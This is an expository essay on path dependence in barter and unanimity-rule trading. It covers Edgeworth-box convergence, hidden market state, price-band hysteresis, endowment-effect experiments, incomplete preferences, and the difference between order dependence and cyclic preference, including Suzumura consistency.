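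Uzawa wanted to know whether barter reaches an end state at all. David and John had to stop trading eventually because there were only finitely many pizzas, but traders of divisible goods can go on forever making smaller and smaller swaps. Suppose Trader 1 swaps 0.4 of *x* for 0.4 of *y*, then 0.2 for 0.2, and keeps halving the amount. Both traders gain every time, but the swaps total only 0.8 of each good. Trader 1's holdings approach (2.8, 1.2), well short of the diagonal, even though a larger swap would have benefited both.

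A proof that barter reaches the contract curve must therefore rule out offers that shrink too fast. *Edgeworth Trading on Networks* (Cassese and Pin, 2018) reviews the first such proofs. In Uzawa's model, the total quantity of each good is fixed and people trade whenever this makes someone better off. He proved that this process always converges to a Pareto optimum, an allocation where no trade can make one person better off without making another worse off. Frank Hahn proved a similar result in the same year for traders who follow the veto rule exactly.

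Simulations agree with the theory. In *Stable processes of exchange*, Maroulis and Reiter (2008) simulated traders with several kinds of preferences and found that the traders reached Pareto optima with high probability. This held even in the economist Herbert Scarf's well-known example, which shows that Walras's price adjustment can fail to converge.

Cassese and Pin also discuss two objections to this kind of model. One is that a beneficial trade might require a large group of people, which would be costly to organise. Later work answered this by showing that if any beneficial exchange is possible, some pair of traders can make one. The more serious objection is that real markets contain speculators, who accept a temporary loss to make a profit later, and a rule that forbids any loss excludes them. Cassese and Pin suggest counting expected future gains as part of a trader's utility. That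 would allow speculation, but the traders would no longer be myopic.

### Equal starts and unequal results

The convergence proofs show that traders approach the contract curve, but not where on the curve they end up. Foley (2010), in *What's wrong with the fundamental existence and welfare theorems?*, argues that this undermines a standard view of markets. The usual theorems assume that all trade happens at the final equilibrium prices. Under this assumption, people with the same preferences and initial holdings end up equally well off, and nobody's holdings change in value when measured at those prices.

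Foley replies that people in a real market can discover equilibrium prices only by first trading at other prices. Who ends up rich then depends on the path of transactions as well as on preferences and initial holdings.

Suppose the economy above is doubled, so that two people start with (3.6, 0.4) and two with (0.4, 3.6). They form two pairs, each with one person of each type. In one pair, the person with more *x* gives 0.9 *x* for 2.3 *y*. In the other, the person with more *x* gives 2.3 *x* for 0.9 *y*. Each person now holds as much *x* as *y*, so trading is over.

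The two people who started with (3.6, 0.4) had identical tastes, but one now has a utility of 7.29 and the other 1.69. At the final exchange rate of one for one, both started with goods worth four units. The first now has goods worth 5.4 units and the second 2.6.

This result holds only if the trades are final. If people could cancel their contracts, the two who hold (1.3, 1.3) would cancel theirs and trade with each other. They come from different pairs and started with opposite goods, so they could reach (2, 2), which would raise each trader's utility from 1.69 to 4. Edgeworth allowed this kind of cancellation, which he called recontracting. Uzawa points out that Walras's theory applies only to markets that permit recontracting or use provisional tickets in place of actual trades. When trades are final, adding traders does not make the result unique, and Donzelli notes that Marshall thought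 so too.

### How far each trade goes

We know that every value from 1.2 to 2.8 is possible, but not which values are likely. *Stochastic Non-Tâtonnement Processes and the Attraction Principle* (Dognini, 2026) simulates trade in this same economy, where both traders value their goods at *x* × *y* and start from (3.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 3.6). At each step, the simulation draws a random price from those at which both traders would like to trade. They trade some amount at that price, then repeat the process until they reach the contract curve.

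The range of possible prices is wide at first. Trader 1 has so much *x* that, in a small trade, they would accept one-ninth of a unit of *y* per unit of *x*, while Trader 2 would give up to nine units. Each trade brings these two valuations closer to the current price, which Dognini calls the attraction principle, so later prices must come from a narrower range.

The spread of end states depends on how far the traders go at each price:

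- If a trade can stop anywhere along the way, the end states form a single peak.
- If each trade continues until at least one person has all they want at the current price, the end states form two peaks.

The competitive equilibrium is the average result in both cases. With two peaks, however, it is not the most likely one.

An example shows why the size of the steps matters. Suppose the first price is half a unit of *y* for each unit of *x*, which favours Trader 2. At that price, Trader 1 wants to sell 1.4 units of *x* for 0.7 of *y*. If they complete this trade, Trader 1 holds (2.2, 1.1) and Trader 2 holds (1.8, 2.9). Each will now veto any allocation they consider worse than this one, so Trader 1 must end with between about 1.56 and 1.72 units of each good. This trade has eliminated nine-tenths of the original range, including the competitive allocation.

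If the traders stop after a tenth of the same trade, the final amount can still be anything from about 1.28 to 2.62. Many later prices will then affect the result, and those that favour Trader 1 will tend to offset those that favour Trader 2. This averaging has little effect after a large first trade.

Dognini also drew prices from a distribution centred on a customary price. When the prices clustered more tightly, so did the end states. The end states clustered around the competitive allocation because the customary price in this example was also the equilibrium price. If the two prices had differed, trading near the customary price would have led the traders away from the competitive allocation.

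Even so, Dognini thinks that competitive equilibrium can be a reasonable forecast for a market that opens every day with the same people and goods. If the goods are perishable, traders benefit from finishing in few steps. Fluctuating prices are costly, and people who did badly one day can change how they trade on the next. These pressures might gradually move the market towards a single price, though Dognini leaves open how. Because the argument depends on repetition, it doesn't apply when people trade only once.

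### Who can trade with whom

With more than two traders, the result also depends on who meets whom. In *Decentralized pure exchange processes on networks*, Cassese and Pin (2024) place traders on a network whose links determine each pair's share of the trading. Each trade is very small, and the two traders split the utility gain equally. This rule fixes the terms of every trade, so any remaining difference between paths comes from the network.

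Cassese and Pin compare star networks, in which everyone else trades only with the person in the centre. That person takes part in every trade and gets half of each gain, and so ends with half of the total gain. Suppose any of three people could be the centre, and there is something to gain from trade. Then at least two of the three stars must lead to different allocations from the same start. If all three led to the same allocation, each of the three people would have half of the total gain, which is impossible.

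A trader at the centre of a star network gets half of the total gain, the largest share that any position in a network can give. In simulations of 61,367 networks of three to seven traders, better-connected traders gained more, and final utilities were more unequal in networks with more unequal connections. But if traders start with very unequal holdings, putting the poorest one in the centre can reduce inequality.

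These results assume more about utility than the veto rule does. To split a gain equally, the traders must compare their utilities. If one trader's utility scale doubles while the other's stays the same, the "equal" split changes, and so does the path. The range from 1.2 to 2.8 would not change, because a veto depends only on whether a trader prefers one bundle to another.

### A market whose answer depends on who is rich

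So far, the path has determined how the traders divide their goods. Someone who deals with the market as a whole may not care about this division or even see it. The path dependence is inward if the path changes only who has what, and outwardly visible if it also changes how the market responds to outside offers. In the second case, the division of goods is a hidden state.

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example of such a hidden state in a dialogue based on conversations with Wentworth. Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Both have logarithmic utilities, but Alice gives peppers twice the weight of mushrooms and Bob does the opposite. Suppose the market price is three peppers per mushroom. At this price, Alice doesn't want to trade if she has six peppers for every mushroom, and Bob doesn't want to trade if he has one and a half.

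An outsider now offers the market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns almost everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the market accepts, because Alice needs only about 49,700 peppers to make the trade worthwhile. If Bob owns almost everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the market refuses, because Bob would want at least 90,000. The price was the same in both markets before the offer, so the outsider could not have used it to predict the answer.

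Soares's version mistakenly swaps Alice's and Bob's ratios of peppers to mushrooms, which is corrected here. Soares also used an offer of only 25,000 peppers. With the right ratios, both Alice and Bob would refuse it because it is below the market price.

The example shows hidden state but not path dependence, because the two markets start with different owners and different stocks. Soares acknowledged in a footnote that the example relies on unequal starting wealth. He had heard that examples that don't rely on it exist for utilities that are not logarithmic, but he had not constructed one. Wentworth told him that the existence of such examples was what mattered in practice.

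### The same start and opposite answers

Even logarithmic utilities allow an example with a single starting point. Let Alice's utility be *p*² × *m*, where *p* is her number of peppers and *m* her number of mushrooms, and let Bob's be *p* × *m*². These formulas rank all bundles exactly as the logarithmic utilities do. Alice starts with 2 peppers and 10 mushrooms, and Bob with 10 peppers and 2 mushrooms, so each has a utility of 40.

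Suppose two offers will reach Alice and Bob. In one, Alice gives 3.33 mushrooms for 8 peppers, which raises her utility to about 667 and Bob's to about 57. In the other, she gives 7.6 mushrooms for 4 peppers, which raises hers to about 86 and Bob's to about 553. They accept whichever comes first, which puts them on the contract curve.

We can check this by comparing how many mushrooms each trader would give up for slightly more pepper. With *m* mushrooms and *p* peppers, Alice would give up to 2*m*/*p* mushrooms per pepper, and Bob would give up to *m*/(2*p*). If Alice has 10 peppers and 6.67 mushrooms and Bob has 2 peppers and 5.33 mushrooms, both rates are 1.33. If Alice has 6 peppers and 2.4 mushrooms and Bob has 6 peppers and 9.6 mushrooms, both rates are 0.8. Since the rates match within each allocation, Alice and Bob have no reason to trade further with each other.

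But the two allocations have different rates, and an outsider can detect this by offering the market one pepper for one mushroom, or one mushroom for one pepper:

| Alice's peppers and mushrooms | Bob's peppers and mushrooms | Value of a pepper in mushrooms | Market gives a mushroom for a pepper? | Market gives a pepper for a mushroom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6.67 | 2 and 5.33 | 1.33 | Yes | No |
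| 8 and 4 (competitive equilibrium) | 4 and 8 | 1 | No | No |
| 6 and 2.4 | 6 and 9.6 | 0.8 | No | Yes |

When Alice has 10 peppers, she accepts the outsider's pepper. She moves to 11 peppers and 5.67 mushrooms, and her utility rises from about 667 to 686. When she has 6 peppers, Bob accepts the opposite trade. He moves from 6 peppers and 9.6 mushrooms to 5 and 10.6, and his utility rises from about 553 to 562.

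The market contains 12 peppers and 12 mushrooms in every row. Someone who knew these totals, the starting holdings and both utility functions still could not predict the final allocation without knowing which offer came first.

Other offers could have produced other prices. On this contract curve, if Alice has *p* peppers, a pepper is worth 8/(16 − *p*) mushrooms. Under the veto rule, she can end with anything from about 4.8 to 10.3 peppers, so the final price can be anywhere from about 0.72 to 1.40 mushrooms. The price rises with Alice's share because she spends two-thirds of her wealth on peppers and Bob spends only one-third, so a trade that makes Alice richer at Bob's expense increases the demand for peppers.

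### When the path leaves no outward trace

The two traders with utility *x* × *y* show no such difference. Wherever they end on the diagonal, each holds equal amounts of the two goods and values a small extra amount of *x* as much as the same extra amount of *y*. An outsider who offers a small trade will get the same answer at *t* = 1.3 as at *t* = 2.7.

The same is true of larger offers if the traders can divide them freely. Suppose the pair has *X* units of one good and *Y* of the other, and Trader 1 holds a share *s* of each. Trader 1's utility is *s*² × *XY*, so its square root is *s* × √(*XY*), and the square root of Trader 2's utility is (1 − *s*) × √(*XY*). These add up to √(*XY*) for any *s*, and no other way of sharing the goods gives a higher sum.

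This sum is 4 at every end state of the original economy, so an outside offer can benefit one trader without hurting the other exactly when it raises *XY* above 16. This condition does not depend on *t*, so the pair responds like a single trader who owns all four units of each good. Economists call this imaginary trader a representative agent.

If one person has to take the whole offer, the pair's earlier trades can again affect which offers it accepts. Suppose an outsider wants one unit of *x* and offers 1.6 of *y*. A trader who holds (2.7, 2.7) will accept, because utility rises from 7.29 to 7.31. A trader who holds (2, 2) will refuse, because utility would fall from 4 to 3.6. The pair would therefore accept this offer after a lopsided trade but refuse it at the competitive equilibrium, unless the two people could share it.

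More generally, the path does not affect the pair's outward behavior when moving wealth from one trader to the other leaves their total demand unchanged at every price. Identical traders who spend fixed fractions of their wealth on each good meet this condition. It can also hold for traders with different tastes if one of the goods works like money.

Marshall considered this second possibility. Suppose nuts are so plentiful that an extra nut is always worth the same to both people. Donzelli shows that for two traders, the final exchange rate and the number of apples traded are then the same on every path, and only the number of nuts paid varies. For example, let *a* apples be worth 10*a* − *a*²/2 nuts to each person. One person has eight apples, and the other has none but has plenty of nuts. They always end with four apples each, and both then value a small extra piece of apple at a rate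 of six nuts per apple. The seller needs at least 16 nuts for the four apples and the buyer will pay up to 32, so the payment can be anything in between. Whatever the payment, an outsider who then wants to buy or sell apples will find the same price.

The hidden state in Alice and Bob's market depends on how one describes the market. Soares pointed out that the market's preferences seem to change if outsiders track only the totals, but are stable if they track who owns what. Alice getting a pepper and Bob getting a pepper are then different outcomes, so the market can treat them differently without its preferences changing. Wentworth replied that these fuller preferences still have gaps, since Alice and Bob can each veto a change that would benefit the other. Soares doubted that capable traders would leave such gaps if they could make side payments.

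## Why reversing the offers does not reverse the change

An agent that trades only by unanimity will refuse to reverse its trades on the same terms. Every accepted trade makes at least one subagent better off, and that subagent vetoes the reverse trade. Once David and John have traded cheese for mushroom and mushroom for pepperoni, they will keep the pepperoni when offered mushroom and then cheese. A series of other trades can't return the agent to an earlier position either, because each accepted trade raises the sum of the subagents' utilities.

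A person with a single ranking also refuses to reverse a trade on the same terms, so this refusal is not evidence of inner conflict. But when prices change, the agent may return to what it held before, though only at a different price from the one at which it left. Between the two prices, what it holds depends on past offers (hysteresis), so restoring the earlier price does not restore the earlier holding.

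### A price band from 40 to 60

Suppose an agent with a shared purse can own one unit of an asset. One subagent values the asset at $40 and the other at $60, and each gets one unit of utility per dollar in the purse. Buying at price *p* changes their utilities by 40 − *p* and 60 − *p*, so the agent buys at $40 or less. Selling changes them by *p* − 40 and *p* − 60, so the agent sells at $60 or more. At $50, the first subagent vetoes buying and the second vetoes selling.

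Here is what happens if the agent starts without the asset and the price moves down, up and back again:

| Price | What the agent does | Owns the asset afterwards? | Change in the purse so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Nothing | No | $0 |
| $35 | Buys | Yes | −$35 |
| $50 | Nothing | Yes | −$35 |
| $65 | Sells | No | +$30 |
| $50 | Nothing | No | +$30 |

At a price of $50, the agent owns the asset if the last price outside the band was $35, but not if it was $65. Someone who valued the asset at exactly $50 would own it at any lower price and not at any higher one, regardless of past prices.

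The band depends only on the lowest and highest valuations. A third subagent with a valuation of $52 would not change it, while one with a valuation of $75 would widen it to $40–$75.

The agent earns at least $20 from a full loop, in which it buys and later sells, because it pays at most $40 and receives at least $60. The same is true if it starts as the owner, sells and later buys back. This is the opposite of a money pump, in which the agent loses money to whoever takes it round the loop. At the least favourable prices, the subagent with the higher valuation gains $20 from buying at $40 and nothing from selling at $60, while the other gains nothing from buying and $20 from selling.

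The band also makes the agent miss smaller gains. If the price swings between $45 and $55, the person with the $50 valuation earns $10 on each round trip, and the committee never trades.

Magnets are a familiar example of hysteresis in physics. A current through a coil can magnetise a piece of iron inside it, and the iron stays partly magnetised when the current returns to zero. Removing the magnetisation takes a current in the opposite direction. As with the asset, the iron's state under the same present conditions can differ depending on which extreme came last.

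The comparison with the iron breaks down because the agent keeps what it is given. Each loop requires energy from the power supply, just as it requires money from the outsider, but the iron turns the energy into heat, which escapes. After a full loop, the agent is back in its old position with at least $20 more. If that money counts as part of its state, the agent never returns to an earlier state, as with the pizzas.

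### When the subagents are probability estimates

The two valuations can come from different probability estimates instead of different tastes. Suppose the asset is a ticket that pays $100 if a certain event happens, and a potential buyer cares only about expected money. If the buyer thinks the chance could be anything from 40% to 60%, the ticket is worth $40 on the lowest estimate and $60 on the highest, which gives the same band.

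Bewley's theory, which has this structure, is one way to formalize the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. But a range of estimates does not by itself produce inertia. At $50, it implies only that the buyer has no preference between having the ticket and not having it, and someone with no preference could also decide by tossing a coin.

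Bewley therefore adds the rule that an agent keeps the status quo unless an alternative looks better on every estimate, and calls this the inertia assumption. The central problem of the later published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is to make this assumption precise and defend its rationality.

The assumption requires a definite status quo, which isn't always obvious. Someone who owns the ticket but has arranged to sell it tomorrow might regard either owning it or having sold it as the status quo. At $50, they would keep the ticket in the first case and let the sale go ahead in the second.

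The results about reversal hold only while the valuations stay fixed. If news changes the estimates, the gain of $20 per loop is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the buyer pays $38 for the ticket and then learns something that lowers the range of estimates to between 20% and 30%. The band is now $20 to $30, so the buyer will sell for $38, undoing the trade on the original terms, or even for $30, at a loss of $8.

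### Turning history into part of the state

The agent looks inconsistent to an observer who sees only prices, because at a price of $50 it sometimes ends up with the asset and sometimes doesn't. Its behavior makes sense once the observer can also see what the agent owns.

Wentworth made this into a general method in 2019. When an agent's preferences depend on how it reached a state, he splits that state into several, one for each way of reaching it, and repeats this until the preferences no longer depend on history. His example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. New York becomes two states that look identical from outside. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other and has no preference between them.

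For this to work, Boston must be split as well. If it remained one state, the traveller would prefer New York reached from Washington over Boston, and Boston over New York reached from Philadelphia. Transitivity would then rank the two New Yorks. With both cities split, the preferences have no cycles and leave the two New Yorks unranked, so some committee with vetoes can represent these preferences.

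This method may relabel path dependence rather than explain it. It can fit any behaviour, since in the worst case one can make the agent's entire history part of its state. It therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies the hidden variable. For example, a reader proposed an agent that goes in circles for a while, notices and stops. Wentworth replied that the agent's visible state repeats but its full state doesn't, because the part that detects cycles has changed.

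The relabelling becomes an explanation when the hidden variable can be observed without watching the choices and is much simpler than the history it replaces. Ownership of the asset meets both conditions, because an auditor could check it and this single yes-or-no fact replaces a price record of any length. In Alice and Bob's market, the variable is who owns what. The traveller's case is weaker because "from Philadelphia" only restates the route. It will explain the preference for Boston only if we learn what the route changed, such as which return ticket the traveller has.

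### Mugs and chocolate bars

People often behave as if they had a price band. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) offered students the same swap in opposite directions. One class at the University of Victoria received coffee mugs, filled in a short questionnaire, and could then exchange the mugs for 400-gram Swiss chocolate bars by holding up a paper marked "trade". Another class started with the chocolate and could exchange it for a mug. A third group chose between the two.

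| Group | Number of students | Ended with a mug | Ended with chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Started with chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Chose freely | 55 | 56% | 44% |

If the starting item made no difference, roughly the same share of each group would have ended with a mug. About 11% of students liked chocolate enough to give up a mug for it, and about 10% liked mugs enough to give up chocolate. If the groups were alike, the remaining students, roughly 79%, would have kept whichever item they received.

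In a second experiment, Knetsch measured this reluctance in dollars. At Simon Fraser University, 41 students received two chocolate bars each and stated the least money they would take for them. Another 39 received two dollars each and stated the fewest bars they would take for the money. A random draw then set the terms of trade, so students did best by answering honestly. On average, those who started with chocolate valued a bar at about $1.83, and those who started with money valued it at about $0.90. These values are the two edges of a band of prices, although they come from different people.

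The pattern also appeared in markets. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs to a random half of the participants and let them trade. Since chance decided who got the mugs, about half of them should have changed hands. Far fewer did, even when participants had opportunities to learn.

### Three explanations of the same band

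Knetsch's explanation is loss aversion, the idea that people give a loss more weight than an equal gain. People measure gains and losses from a reference point, which here is what they already own. A student who has a mug feels its loss more than the gain of the chocolate, and a student who has the chocolate feels its loss more than the gain of a mug.

Mandler's explanation is incomplete preferences. Many students would have no preference between a mug and a chocolate bar and would keep whichever they had, though they would still trade for a good enough offer.

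Buying and selling prices cannot tell us which explanation is right. All of these agents buy below $40 and sell above $60:

- the committee whose members value the asset at $40 and $60
- a person who values it at $50 but loses $10 in fees or effort on every trade
- a loss-averse person who values it at about $49 and gives losses about 1.22 times as much weight as gains

The loss-averse person buys when 49 is more than 1.22 × *p*, so when the price is below about $40. They sell when *p* is more than 1.22 × 49, or about $60.

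A round trip is worth different amounts to these agents. If they buy at almost exactly $40 and sell at almost exactly $60, both members of the committee end up $20 better off. The person with trading costs spends the whole $20 on the costs of the two trades. The loss-averse person has $20 more but felt no net gain from either trade. Whether that person is better off depends on whether we count the money or the feelings. This illustrates Mandler's complaint that there is no fixed standard of welfare when preferences shift with ownership.

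Mandler also argues that if people keep the status quo because their preferences are incomplete, the habit serves their interests and they have no reason to drop it. The low trading in Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's repeated markets fits this argument, but it would also fit a stable aversion to losses.

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler doubted that much of a band exists. In papers published in 2005 and 2007, the two economists argued that the experimental procedures themselves could produce the results. Participants might misunderstand how the pricing works, or think that an experimenter who hands them an item is giving them a present or hinting that it is the better one. When Plott and Zeiler trained participants and removed such cues, they found little or no sign of the effect.

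Knetsch guarded against misunderstanding in the pricing experiment by giving students a practice question first and ending the session for any group in which more than a quarter got it wrong. The mug experiment is more open to the objection, because students held the first item for a while and had to ask for a swap in front of the class.

Ericson and Fuster (2013), in *The Endowment Effect*, reviewed this dispute and concluded that loss aversion was still the leading explanation, though it might need more than one reference point. A popular version of the theory, by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, takes the reference point to be what people expect to have. This version has done badly in some direct tests:

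- Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, treated a mug and a pen alike except for how likely participants were to end up owning each. Expectations alone reproduced none of Knetsch's effect.
- *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) varied the chance that people would have to exchange their item. A higher chance should make them more willing to trade, since they already expect to lose the item, but the results contradicted this.

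These failures are evidence against the idea that people's expectations set their reference point, but not against loss aversion relative to what people own. They are also not evidence of preference gaps.

In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, Gal argues that loss aversion isn't needed to explain the standard experiments. Giving something up in these experiments always means changing the status quo as well, so the results could come from a reluctance to change. Gal derives this reluctance from the assumptions that people need a motive to act and that their preferences are often too vague to supply one. This is close to Mandler's account, but in Gal's, people keep the status quo because they have no reason to change it, so no cautious rule is needed.

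Another experiment is hard for both main theories to explain. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) varied whether the options were ambiguous, meaning that people did not know the probabilities. It found a bias towards the status quo when exactly one option was ambiguous, but none when both were or neither was. Loss aversion does not explain why the bias would depend on ambiguity in this way. Bewley's theory can explain why there was no bias without ambiguity, since all the estimates are the same when the probabilities are known. But if two ambiguous options depend on different unknown events, some estimates should usually favour one option and some the other, so people should keep what they have.

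### Choosing before anyone owns anything

Choices between items that nobody owns yet give better evidence of preference gaps, because the chooser has no item to lose. If people will pay to postpone such a choice, loss aversion about owned goods is not the obvious reason.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed people all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group of 128 had to choose from each menu. Another 154 people could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, everyone made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one person in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred at that menu paid £1 in the first of two experiments and 50 pence in the second.

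In the group that could defer, 35% did so at least once, and these people deferred at nearly half of the menus. One participant, for example, chose headset V over W and Y, and Z over W and Y, but deferred when V and Z were both available. This person probably ranked V and Z above the others but couldn't rank them against each other.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared two models of the people who deferred. In one, a person has a complete ranking and always chooses. In the other, preferences may have gaps, and a person chooses only if they prefer one item to everything else on the menu. The model with gaps fitted better for 81% of these people and fitted 30% of them perfectly. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit does not prove that gaps caused the deferrals.

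People who could defer were also more consistent in the choices they did make. Of them, 71% never contradicted an earlier choice, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. This is partly because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After subtracting the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent by luck, the figures were 61% and 57%.

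The difference was largest among people who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire. Of these, 78% were consistent when they could defer and 47% when they could not. Among decisive people, the figures were 72% and 70%. One would expect this if indecisive people have more gaps in their preferences and forcing them to choose produces arbitrary answers.

Some of the gaps may have been temporary. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished between incompleteness caused by limited information and incompleteness caused by unresolved conflicts of value. In the first experiment, participants could try out the headsets before their final choice, so they might have deferred to learn more. The second experiment removed this option, and people deferred about as often. Limited information is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though some participants may have wanted to put off a difficult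 task.

Deferral is evidence of gaps in preferences, but the veto rule does not predict it. If every subagent prefers any headset to none, a unanimity trader that starts with nothing will accept the first headset it is offered. It has difficulty only when several are offered at once, because the rule does not determine which improvement to take.

### Models that fill in the missing rule

*Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) models a chooser who judges options by several criteria, which correspond to subagents. The chooser leaves the status quo only for an option that does better on every criterion. If several options qualify, the chooser picks the one with the highest overall score, which combines the criteria.

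If David and John scored each option by the sum of their utilities, mushroom would get 3, anchovy 4 and pepperoni 5. If they had cheese and were offered a choice of all three, they would take pepperoni. But if they already had anchovy, they would keep it despite its lower score, because pepperoni is worse for David. The score therefore removes order dependence only when the offers arrive together.

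*Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model* (Gerasimou, 2015) uses a single set of preferences instead of a score. These preferences may leave some pairs of items unranked, and they don't depend on what the person owns. Someone who owns an item gives it up only for one they prefer, and only if they prefer nothing else on the menu to the new item. Someone who owns none of the items chooses one that they prefer to at least one other, as long as they prefer nothing on the menu to it. If they can't rank any of the items against another, they defer the choice.

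Under this model, if David and John had no pizza and were offered pepperoni and anchovy, they would defer. Adding mushroom to the menu would make them choose pepperoni, because both prefer it to mushroom. Consumer researchers call this the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it is also available. Mushroom also made pepperoni a more likely end state when the offers came one at a time.

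An earlier version, *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012), also covers people who must choose. If they cannot rank any of the options, they may pick any of them. This could explain Knetsch's third group, which could not defer and split 56% to 44%.

The two models differ on whether owning something can outweigh a preference. In Gerasimou's model, a person who prefers a mug to chocolate when they own neither will also give up chocolate for a mug. In Masatlioglu and Ok's, the same person may refuse that trade. Knetsch's results cannot settle this, because each student faced only one of the three situations.

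A better test would first offer a person a free choice between two items, with a small fee for deferring. Later, it would give the same person the item they had not chosen and offer a swap. If many people chose without deferring and then kept the item they had rejected, that would count against Gerasimou's model. This result would not distinguish Masatlioglu and Ok's model from loss aversion, since both allow it.

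Judging by the existing figures, preference gaps seem to be only part of the explanation. About 79% of Knetsch's students would apparently have kept either item, but only 35% of the people choosing headsets ever deferred the choice. The goods and the costs of hesitating differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, if preference gaps alone had kept the students from trading, one might expect more people to have paid a small fee to avoid choosing a headset.

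## How order dependence differs from cyclic preference

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay a cent for each of these swaps. Starting with A, it pays a cent for B, another for C and a third to get A back. It is now three cents poorer and will accept the same three offers again, and nothing in its preferences ever ends the trading. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces this argument against cyclic preferences to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes.

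A unanimity trader with finitely many possible states always stops, because it can never return to a state it has left. Its possible fault is that the state it stops in may depend on the order in which trades are offered. In the terminology of rewriting systems, cyclic preference is a failure to terminate, and order dependence is a failure of confluence.

### One disagreement under two voting rules

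Cyclic preferences can come from a rule that sounds sensible. *Testing Transitivity* describes three gambles from a set that Butler and Pogrebna designed in 2018:

- A pays £10 for certain.
- B pays £15 with a probability of two-thirds and £3 otherwise.
- C pays £27 with a probability of one-third and £5 otherwise.

Someone might always choose whichever of two gambles is more likely to pay more. If the draws are independent, B pays more than A with probability 2/3, C pays more than B with probability 5/9, and A pays more than C with probability 2/3, so this person's preferences are cyclic.

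The same payoffs can serve as the utilities of a committee with three members:

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| C | 27 | 5 | 5 |

A committee that decides by majority vote has the same cycle. Members 1 and 2 vote to replace A with B, members 1 and 3 vote to replace B with C, and members 2 and 3 vote to replace C with A. If each member has a veto, none of these swaps or their reverses can pass, because at least one member opposes each. The committee therefore has a preference gap between each pair.

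The order of offers matters under both rules. Suppose the committee starts with nothing, which every member values at zero, and is offered A, B and C once each in exchange for whatever it holds. In all six possible orders, the committee with vetoes ends with the first option offered, and the majority committee ends with the last. For example, in the order A, C, B, the majority committee takes A, refuses C and then trades A for B.

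One round of offers therefore can't show whether an agent's preferences have gaps or a cycle, because its end state may depend on the order of offers in either case. A second round can show the difference, because the committee with vetoes then refuses every offer, while the majority committee keeps trading. If the majority committee ended the first round with C after the order A, B, C, it now trades C for A, A for B and B for C, and would do so even if each trade cost a cent.

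### Why the trading stops

Each accepted trade raises the subagents' total utility, so an agent with *n* possible states can make at most *n* − 1 trades.

Fees don't make cycles possible. If a swap costs a cent, each subagent compares the new option minus the cent with what the agent has now, and the agent accepts the trade only if no subagent would be worse off. A series of accepted trades therefore can't leave any subagent worse off than at the start. Returning to A with three cents less would leave every subagent that values money worse off, so no series of accepted trades can lead there.

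A similar total exists for any agent without cyclic preferences, whether or not it has subagents. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, use Douglas Bridges's theorem that strict preferences over a countable set of options contain no cycles if and only if one can assign each option a number so that a preferred option always has a higher number. No such numbers exist for the agent that pays three cents, because A's number would have to be lower than B's, B's lower than C's, and C's lower than A's.

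Wentworth calls these numbers a "weak utility function" in *Why Subagents?*, the 2019 essay that introduced the pizza committee. For a finite set of options, one can find them by listing the options so that each comes after every option it beats, then numbering them in that order. Pepperoni and mushroom can go in either order. The numbers guarantee that the committee will stop trading, but they don't determine where, because it sometimes refuses an option with a higher number.

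### Suzumura consistency

An agent that trades only for options it strictly prefers will stop trading if its strict preferences contain no cycles. If the agent may also swap options it is indifferent between, a stronger condition is needed to guarantee that it stops.

An agent weakly prefers *x* to *y*, written *x* ≽ *y*, if it considers *x* at least as good as *y*. It then either strictly prefers *x*, written *x* ≻ *y*, or is indifferent between the two. If there is a gap between *x* and *y*, the agent weakly prefers neither.

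Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. That is, if *x*₁ ≽ *x*₂, *x*₂ ≽ *x*₃ and so on up to *x*ₙ, then the agent does not strictly prefer *x*ₙ to *x*₁. The economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced this condition in 1976.

Under the veto rule, a cycle of weak preferences never contains a strict preference. A unanimity trader weakly prefers *x* to *y* when no subagent gets less utility from *x* than from *y*. If the trader goes round a cycle, moving each time to an option it weakly prefers, no subagent's utility ever falls, and each subagent's utility ends where it started. Each subagent's utility must therefore stay the same throughout, so none of the preferences is strict.

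The condition also shows why it matters that gaps are not ties. If the pizza committee's gaps between pepperoni and mushroom, with or without an extra dollar, were ties, there would be a forbidden cycle:

mushroom ≽ pepperoni ≽ mushroom plus a dollar ≻ mushroom.

The first two links don't exist because they are gaps. Only one of the three links is strict, so a test for strict cycles alone would miss the difference.

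Suzumura proved that the preferences have a completion if and only if they meet this condition. *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) defines an extension of a preference as a relation that keeps all its weak and strict preferences. A completion is an extension that also ranks every pair and is transitive.

The condition is necessary because a completion would have to keep any forbidden cycle in the original preferences. By transitivity, the completion would then rank *x*₁ at least as high as *x*ₙ while also ranking *x*ₙ strictly above *x*₁, which is a contradiction.

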